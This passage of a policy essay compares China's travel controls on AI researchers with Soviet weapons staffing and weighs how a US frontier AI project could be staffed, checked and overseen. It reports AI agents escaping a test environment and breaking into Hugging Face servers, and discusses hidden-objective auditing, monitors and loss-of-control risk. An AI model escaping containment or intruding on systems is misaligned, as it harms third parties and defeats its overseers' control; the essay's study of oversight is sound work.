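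Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026) describes both founders as based in Singapore. Their experience resembles Kapitsa's in 1934, when the Soviet government kept him from leaving after a visit home, except that the Soviet government wanted his work, while the Chinese officials were investigating a sale. China routinely stops people from leaving when they may be under investigation, as Fortune points out, so the authorities might have treated founders in another industry the same way.

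The blocked sale may matter as much to other founders as the travel ban, because selling to a large foreign company is one of the main ways a founder can get rich. By blocking it, the Chinese government prevented the kind of large financial reward that the Soviet government had promised its scientists if they succeeded.

### Wider controls at private companies

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg News reported that Chinese government agencies had begun restricting travel by AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), people whose advanced AI work the government considered strategically important now needed official approval to go abroad. The story cited anonymous "people familiar with the matter" without saying how many. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent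 at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026), published the same day, said the news agency could not immediately verify the report. Several other outlets repeated Bloomberg's report, so their articles add no independent evidence.

The restrictions covered startup founders, researchers and executives. In *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, Nusca (2026) noted that it was unclear whether officials chose people by seniority or by role. The Next Web suggests that the number of people affected was growing towards several thousand, but cites no count. If officials restricted only people they considered strategically important, the number could be much smaller.

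It is also hard to tell who is responsible for the controls. Government agencies decide whether someone may travel, but the employer often holds their passport. Managers sometimes describe this as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, so an employee who wants to object may not know whom to approach. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another leading laboratory, had not commented publicly by that evening.

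### The regulation of September 2026

The government published formal rules on 31 July 2026, and they took effect on 15 September. Article 4, in the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), allows the authorities to stop Chinese citizens from leaving on three grounds:

- **Immigration offences.** People who have served administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally can face a ban of six months to three years.
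- **Crimes and other unlawful acts abroad.** If these harm national security or interests, the ban can last for the same period, starting when the person returns to China.
- **Breaches of technology rules.** If someone violates export controls or the rules on importing and exporting technology, and this may endanger industrial or technological security, ministries can impose a ban. The article sets no maximum length.

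Lawyers and trade specialists disagree about how broadly the article applies. Song and Guan (2026), who advise companies on the rules, write that a ban requires a violation, so a person's occupation or employer alone is not enough. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese trade-security organisation, thinks the article provides a clear legal basis for banning anyone who may threaten national security, even if they have not broken a specific law, such as one on export controls.

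Song and Guan's reading fits the wording of the technology clause better. But they also note that the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already allowed exit bans. Under that law, ministries can bar citizens who may endanger national security or interests from leaving, even without a violation. The new rules' requirement of a violation therefore protects researchers less than it seems to.

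A researcher could also break the technology rules without carrying anything across the border. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether remote access, cloud storage or even a conversation could count as transferring controlled technology abroad. They single out research staff in AI and several other fields, and recommend a legal review before an employee joins a foreign competitor. Export controls don't cover all AI knowledge, but an expert would find it hard to work abroad without using what he had learned in his old job.

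The authorities must normally tell the banned person in writing the facts and reasons behind the ban and how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation. National security is also the most likely reason for a travel ban on an AI researcher, so the exception could apply to many of the people who most need the protection.

ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China said the measures were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travellers. Shen Yu-chung, a deputy head of Taiwan's council on mainland affairs, told reporters the rules "legalize" border controls that previously had no legal foundation. Taiwan's government has political reasons to criticise Beijing, and his claim is too strong because the 2013 law already gave such controls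 some legal basis. But he is right that the new text spells out a ground for bans that officials had previously left vague.

The regulation did not give the passport system the same legal basis. Song and Guan distinguish an employer's custody of travel documents from a ban that border officers enforce, because the two have different legal bases and procedures. A researcher can therefore be legally free to leave China but unable to travel because their employer holds their passport.

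### Pay, funding and programmes for returning researchers

China has also spent heavily on bringing researchers home. The Thousand Talents Plan, which the government started in 2008, offered scientists abroad a million yuan, research money and help with housing if they came to work in China. Officials stopped publicising it after American authorities began investigating its members, but national and local programmes have continued to offer similar benefits. Unlike the Soviet prizes of 1946, which rewarded a specified result, these programmes pay people for coming.

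Private AI companies compete for staff with salaries and shares, so the government's rules for those companies affect researchers' pay. In late April 2026 the planning commission and other agencies told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American money in new funding rounds without clearance, according to The Next Web. Moonshot and other startups were also considering moving their legal home back to mainland China. Chinese investors and the state may replace the American money, but until they do, the companies have less to spend on the researchers the government wants to keep.

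Chinese researchers were already becoming less likely to work in America before China imposed travel controls. MacroPolo, an American research group, studied researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. In 2022, 47 per cent of them had taken their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019. Over the same period, the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent, while the share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent. Many people who trained in China still worked elsewhere, but a growing number stayed or returned without travel controls. These figures are four years old and exclude researchers whose companies do not let them publish.

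### How far the Soviet comparison goes

The two systems differ most in choice of employer. A Soviet engineer who received a transfer order had little say, but a Chinese AI researcher can choose among DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance, Moonshot and many others. In terms of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, travel controls reduce the researcher's outside option abroad but leave the domestic one mostly intact, so Chinese companies must still outbid each other for talent.

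That also gives researchers more **freedom to resign**. The threat that worked on Gladyshev would be weaker against a DeepSeek employee, who can look for work at a rival across town. Song and Guan treat even a move to a foreign competitor as a matter for legal review, which implies that such moves are still possible. It is unclear how quickly an employee who resigns gets his passport back, or whether officials keep restricting his travel because of what he knows.

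Nothing in the reports resembles the isolation of Arzamas-16. The researchers live with their families in large cities, and their companies publish papers and release models that anyone can download. Even the Manus founders could travel within China while under review. The controls are closer to those of the Soviet project's later years, when staff could travel within the country but not abroad. Chinese companies need customers, investors and new recruits, so they would find it hard to work in a closed city.

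The **penalties** are also much lighter in the known cases. The reports describe people losing their freedom to travel, and the Manus founders lost the sale of their company, but none describes a researcher going to prison for refusing to hand in a passport. Song and Guan say that when public officials fail to return a travel document to their employer, it is generally an internal disciplinary matter. Disclosing state secrets can still lead to prison in China, so a researcher whose employer says his work may involve them has good reason to be careful.

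Chinese officials seem to worry about what AI researchers could tell foreigners, as Soviet officials did about the German specialists, and this is the closest similarity between the two systems. Travel controls are a poor safeguard on their own, because a researcher can pass on a training method by video call and AI methods become outdated much faster than centrifuge designs.

### Do the controls keep researchers in China?

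There is no good evidence yet on how the controls have affected migration. The Next Web reports that the migration of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, but gives no source for the figure. Even if the figure is correct, it mostly covers years before the controls. It also seems to include migrants from every country, so American visa policy or better jobs elsewhere could explain much of the fall.

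A useful test of the travel controls would compare restricted researchers with similar colleagues who kept their passports, and count how many in each group later took jobs abroad. Outsiders cannot do this because neither the government nor the companies publish lists of the people they restrict. A low number of departures alone would not show that the controls work, since many of these researchers are well paid, have families in China and might have stayed anyway.

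The controls could also discourage people from coming back. Nusca reports that Damien Ma, director of the research centre Carnegie China, told a Singapore newspaper in May 2026 that "carrots are more important than sticks" for keeping talent. This is an expert's judgement and not a measurement, but the reasoning is sound. A researcher in California who is offered a post in Beijing now has to consider that he may not be able to leave again, and would probably want more money to take that risk. The effect should be strongest among people with good offers abroad, whom the return programmes most want to attract.

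## Could a frontier AI project be staffed without volunteers?

China's travel controls keep AI researchers in the country but let them choose their employer. A government that wanted the best of them in one project would need stronger measures if too few volunteered. The United States could lawfully make a researcher's other jobs much less attractive, above all by controlling who gets AI chips, but it currently has no power to order a civilian to do research. Pressure would be least useful in alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, because poor work there can be hard to tell from good work.

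### What the proposals say about staff

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gives the fullest description of life inside such a project in *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have moved a few hundred core researchers to a secure site, where they will face "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his) and to work with the government much as Boeing does, though he thinks the military might end up employing the researchers directly.

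Aschenbrenner writes that those who "get the call" will have a duty to serve the free world. He admits that the site will lack the comforts AI researchers have now, but expects the same small circle of people to talk about AI all weekend. He does not say what happens to someone who declines. He is mainly forecasting, so he did not need to design a recruitment policy, but his forecast depends on the few hundred people who are called turning up.

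The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made its first recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every cognitive task. The commission asked for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for a "DX Rating", the highest priority for defence supplies. The recommendation does not mention staff, but the commission presumably expected the companies to provide them.

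*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats foreign researchers as the main difficulty. It argues against a secret national project, which it pictures as a desert compound where many of the top researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. It attributes this plan to the commission, whose recommendation mentions no desert, though Aschenbrenner ends his chapter with "See you in the desert, friends." The paper says that Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that many other staff would struggle to get a security clearance. It argues that removing these people would send them to work abroad, and that the project would then have to move everyone else somewhere isolated. The paper cites no source for the percentage, but it is believable, since almost half the researchers in MacroPolo's 2022 sample took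 their first degree in China.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, imagines China building a giant data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power station, in a closed zone with secure offices and homes to which researchers eventually move. This is the nearest thing in the AI literature to Arzamas-16, and it goes far beyond the controls reported in China so far. The American company in the story has a defence contract that requires clearances for everyone working on its models. It sidelines or dismisses some foreigners, people with suspect politics and people who sympathise with AI safety concerns, the last group because they might leak information.

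Other writers pay more attention to who would control the project. In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought weighed how having just one Western project would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. They leaned against it, mainly because it would concentrate power. Their worry applies to staff too, because a single project would be the only domestic employer for anyone who wanted to do this work. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on more than 100 interviews with people ranging from AI researchers to special forces operators, warns that a national project would be hard to set up and secure.

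Supporters of a "CERN for AI" want an international laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre near Geneva. They usually hope that shared computing power, a public mission and good salaries will attract people. Most scientists who use CERN's machines work for universities in their home countries, so they can take part without giving up their jobs. This arrangement would be much harder to copy in a laboratory that had to keep its methods secret.

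### Pay, mission and computing power

A project short of volunteers would naturally start by offering more money. The law caps civil servants' salaries far below what AI companies pay, but a government can avoid the cap by hiring a contractor. Matching competitors' offers would be harder. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of 100 million dollars.

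Merging the laboratories would reduce that competition and probably lower pay. Competition law normally stops employers from agreeing among themselves to hold wages down. In 2010, the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other companies end agreements not to recruit one another's staff. The US government could try to shield the merged laboratories from such cases by using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives companies some protection when they cooperate under official "voluntary agreements".

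The law hardly limits appeals to **mission**. The Soviet designers believed they were protecting their country from an American bomb, and an American project could make a similar case about China. But some of the people the project most needed might see it as the danger, and a patriotic appeal would do little to change their minds.

**Computing power** gives the government much more leverage, because a researcher who studies the largest models needs thousands of scarce chips. Under the Defense Production Act's section on *Priority in contracts and orders*, the president can put defence contracts ahead of all others and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as needed for national defence. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without seriously disrupting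 that market.

The same section excludes "contracts of employment" from the priority power. The president could therefore send a company's chips to the project but could not use this power to send its engineers. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, the original Act of 1950 also included powers to cap wages and settle labour disputes, which Congress let expire in 1953. The closest thing left to a call-up is a volunteer pool of industry executives who may enter government service in an emergency.

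A researcher could still resign from the project, but if the project had most of the country's chips, she could not do the same research elsewhere in the United States. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the government would have lowered her outside option without threatening her. This seems the most realistic form of pressure, because it requires no new law and officials could honestly describe it as supply policy.

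Using the Defense Production Act to allocate chips might not survive a court challenge. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*). Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026. A House bill would renew them for five years but restrict the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). On 8 October the Department of Energy announced up to 150 million dollars under the Act (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*). This suggests that the Act's funding powers survived, but it doesn't show whether the power to allocate chips did.

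The government can also pressure a whole company. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein distinguishes two possible orders. The first would require Anthropic to supply the existing model without its contractual restrictions, and he thinks the Act's broad wording slightly favours the government there. The second would require the company to retrain Claude without its safeguards, which looks more like demanding a new product, and the Act does not clearly allow that.

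Even a valid order to retrain Claude would bind Anthropic, not its engineers. If they resigned, the company would have to find others who knew how to do the work. Rozenshtein adds that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat alone might change the company's behaviour.

### Clearances, rival employers and travel

A clearance requirement helps a project keep spies out but doesn't help it recruit. American courts rarely question a decision to deny clearance, and in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to one. Foreigners can usually get only limited access to secrets, so enforcing the requirement strictly would exclude many of the people the project wanted. Los Alamos relied heavily on refugees from Europe, and the Soviet directorate overlooked suspicious biographies when it needed someone badly enough. An American project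 would probably also make exceptions for its most valuable people.

To stop staff from joining rivals, the project could ask them to sign non-compete agreements, but California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, does not enforce them. Congress could override state law for a national project. For rivals abroad, the government already has a precedent. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help make advanced chips in China. A similar rule for frontier AI would let researchers travel but make it a crime to do certain work abroad without a licence.

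Keeping people in the country would be harder. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court called the right to travel part of constitutionally protected liberty, and ruled that the State Department could not refuse passports to suspected communists without clear authority from Congress. But in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Court let the government revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing undercover agents. The government could probably stop a researcher who was about to give secrets to China, but it would have a weaker case against one who knew a lot and wanted a job in London. Withdrawing American passports would not stop foreign nationals from leaving, since they have their own.

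The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, subject to restrictions that are set out in law and necessary for national security or similar aims. In 1999 the UN committee that interprets the covenant said that a state could not stop someone from leaving merely because they held state secrets. The Soviet treatment of weapon designers would have been unlawful by that standard. However, the committee's opinion is not binding, and while the United States ratified the covenant in 1992, China has signed but never ratified it.

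### Conscription

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution bans involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in practice made it a crime to take an advance on wages and then quit. A government project therefore could not prosecute a researcher for resigning, even if he had signed a five-year contract. But it could sue him for damages or make him repay a bonus.

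The Supreme Court upheld the military draft in 1918, but the power to call people up lapsed in 1973 and Congress would have to restore it. The draft authorities have long kept a standby plan for calling up doctors, nurses and other health workers by occupation, which could serve as a model for drafting AI researchers. But men on temporary visas don't have to register, so a draft would miss many foreign researchers unless Congress changed the rules.

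In 1944, when the United States was desperate for wartime labour, President Roosevelt asked Congress for a law that would let him assign civilians to war work, but Congress never passed it. The army did, however, send young men it had already drafted who had scientific training to work as soldiers at Los Alamos and the other atomic sites. If the United States ever compelled people to work on AI, it would probably use this method. It would get junior engineers more easily than senior scientists, many of whom would be too old for any likely draft.

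The main international rule is the Forced Labour Convention of 1930, which covers work that people have not volunteered for and do under threat of a penalty. It exempts purely military work done as compulsory military service, but commercial AI research would not qualify as purely military, and neither would much of a national project's work. It also exempts work during emergencies that endanger the population, such as war, fire or flood. A government might describe a race with China as an emergency, but the convention's examples are immediate disasters rather than long competitions.

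A second convention, from 1957, bans forced labour as a way of mobilising workers for economic development. The United States has ratified only this one, while China ratified both in 2022. Neither treaty has a court that could free a conscripted researcher, so domestic law would matter more. An international project could not conscript anyone itself and would depend on member states to send people.

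### How far the Soviet comparison holds

An AI project would face shortages similar to those of the Soviet project. The main Soviet institutes had only a few hundred physicists in 1945, and Aschenbrenner's core team would be about as small. In both cases, a manager could name the people he wanted and would notice if one stayed away. Secrecy would also prevent an AI project from advertising all its work, and a DX Rating would serve much the same purpose as the red stripe on Soviet atomic orders.

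The most important difference is that AI researchers can find work abroad. A Soviet physicist who fell out with Beria could at best hope to move to a quieter institute. An AI researcher who disliked an American project could work in London, Paris or Toronto, and a Chinese national could go home to a well-paid job. Heavy pressure by the American government might therefore drive some researchers to China, which is now trying to keep such people by holding their passports.

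The Soviet managers also had a foreign design for their first bomb and knew that it worked. A country trying to catch up in AI is in a somewhat similar position. It can study its rivals' products and papers, and some rivals release whole models, so it knows roughly what is possible and can set its staff realistic targets. The leading project has nobody to copy, so its managers would be closer to those who backed the "pipe", a hydrogen bomb design that could not work however hard people tried. The Soviet experience with transfer orders and deadlines is therefore a better guide for a project that is behind than for one that is ahead.

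### Checking capability work and alignment work

Managers can check much of the work that makes AI more capable. If an engineer says she has made training cheaper, another team can run her code and compare the cost. If she says a model has become better at programming, that team can test it on problems it has never seen. Tests can mislead, especially when people train a model to pass them, but a secret set of new problems exposes most such cases. A reluctant engineer would struggle to hide poor work for long, just as a Soviet chemist could not pass off impure uranium.

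Withheld ideas are harder to detect, because a researcher who thinks of a better training method and keeps quiet looks the same as one who never thought of it. The Soviet project had the same difficulty with Landau. A frontier AI project could probably compel people to do assigned engineering, but it would get fewer new ideas from them than from people who wanted to be there.

Alignment research has this problem too, and a worse one. Suppose a team examines a new model for signs that it would deceive its users, and finds none. Either the model is honest or the team did not look hard enough, and the manager sees the same report in both cases. A manager with a deadline also wants that report. A team that slacks off can therefore please its manager, whereas Soviet suppliers got into trouble for delivering bad graphite. The mistake may show up only years later, in a stronger model, after the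 team has received its bonus.

Threats could make this worse. A researcher who expects punishment for delaying a release has a reason to look less carefully. The effort formula also implies that punishment cannot encourage care if managers blame careful researchers as often as careless ones.

But managers can check some alignment work by planting a flaw and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the goal. Three teams found it, and the fourth, which had less access to the model, did not. A project could use such exercises to score its researchers and measure a monitoring system by the share of planted attacks it catches.

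Repeating the exercise makes it much easier to tell careful teams from careless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful team finds 80 per cent of planted flaws and a careless one finds 40 per cent. With a single model, the careful team fails one time in five, so a failure is weak evidence about effort. With 20 independent models and a pass mark of 13, the careful team fails about 3 per cent of the time and the careless team about 98 per cent. Managers could then reward careful teams and rarely punish them by mistake.

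Replication and rival teams can serve some of the same purpose. A second team can repeat an experiment, or earn a bonus for breaking the first team's safeguards, much as the Gorky and Kirov factories competed over diffusion machines. For a method that must detect a known kind of attack, this may be nearly as good a check as a capability benchmark.

These checks work less well for flaws nobody has thought to plant. A team that is good at finding planted flaws may still miss one that arises naturally in training. Rival teams can also share a blind spot, or the backup team may understand the problem less well, as Tikhonov's did. Someone still has to notice when the tests are measuring the wrong thing and tell a manager who does not want to hear it. A compelled researcher has little reason to do that, since nobody could blame him for failing to raise an objection they had never thought of. If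 a project has only a few willing people, it should probably assign them to this job first.

### Whether automation removes the shortage

AI systems now do a growing share of AI research, which may matter more than any recruitment policy. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish this help from an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research.

They give the example of a single AI that does world-class research at about 100 times human speed, with 10,000 copies working at once. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A project with such a system would hardly need to recruit researchers. But they think people who started recursive self-improvement at full speed would very probably lose control of it, so a cautious project would still need human staff.

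Short of that, automation will probably first replace people who watch a process and follow procedures, as the Soviet plant operators did, because managers can easily check whether a system does this work well. The Soviet project needed tens of thousands of such people and used its fences and compulsory assignments largely to get them. An AI project already needs far fewer, and may soon need hardly any. It would still need people to choose the questions and judge the answers, but it could need fewer of them too as AI systems improve.

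Automation would also make a government less dependent on researchers' consent as chips took over more of the work, because the government can allocate chips under existing law but cannot conscript researchers. That would solve the recruitment problem but also remove a check on the people in charge. At present, researchers who think a project has become dangerous can slow it by resigning together. Aschenbrenner notes that the head of a private laboratory with superintelligent AI might be able to overthrow the government without his employees' cooperation, because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of an official running a national project.

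The remaining staff would matter more. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a hard limit on how much AI systems may speed up the project's research, so that people can still oversee it. It also recommends preparing a list of safety research for automated researchers. Under such a limit, the supply of trustworthy human overseers would set the project's pace. The project would again be short of people, and although it would need fewer of them, the shortage would be more serious. The overseers would have to check alignment research done by AI systems, which could also look better than it was. Saving money on recruitment would not justify giving that job to people who were there against their will.

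### Candour and the OpenAI dismissals

Safety research depends on people reporting bad news, and a recent dispute at OpenAI shows how secrecy rules can complicate this even in a private company. The dispute stems from an incident that OpenAI revealed in July 2026. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to find information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

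On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reported both sides for the Associated Press. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. It did not say publicly what information was involved.

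The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep advanced AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company answered the letter with an internal memo as well as its public statement.

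Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher might break a confidentiality rule because he thought an evaluator needed to know something. A company has good reason to enforce such rules when rivals and foreign spies want its secrets. The three also fear that the communications about their dismissal have discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. Nobody has measured this, but it is plausible whichever side is right, because colleagues who do not know exactly which actions led to the dismissals may avoid anything similar.

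The researchers could at least publish their letter, talk to reporters and look for work at another laboratory. In a classified project, they might not have been able to do any of these. The Supreme Court ruled in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) that a former CIA officer had to give up the profits from a book he published without official review, although the government did not claim in that case that the book contained secrets. Researchers who revealed secrets could go to prison. If the project had absorbed the other laboratories, the researchers would also have no other comparable employer in the country.

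A proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues could have a similar effect without a merger. They suggest that companies and government agencies share information about dismissed employees who present a high security risk. This would help stop a spy from moving between laboratories. But without an independent appeal, it would also let a manager end a critic's career across the industry, much as the party organiser at NII-9 could threaten to end Gladyshev's.

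Lev Altshuler could speak his mind at Sarov because Khariton and Zavenyagin protected him, and nobody else there could count on the same treatment. A modern project could give every researcher more dependable protection by clearing outside evaluators to see its secrets and letting staff talk to them without a manager's permission. The three researchers asked OpenAI for part of this when they urged it to keep its promise to allow independent safety monitors inside the company. The rules would also have to specify in advance what staff may tell the evaluators, since Korbak and OpenAI now disagree about this.
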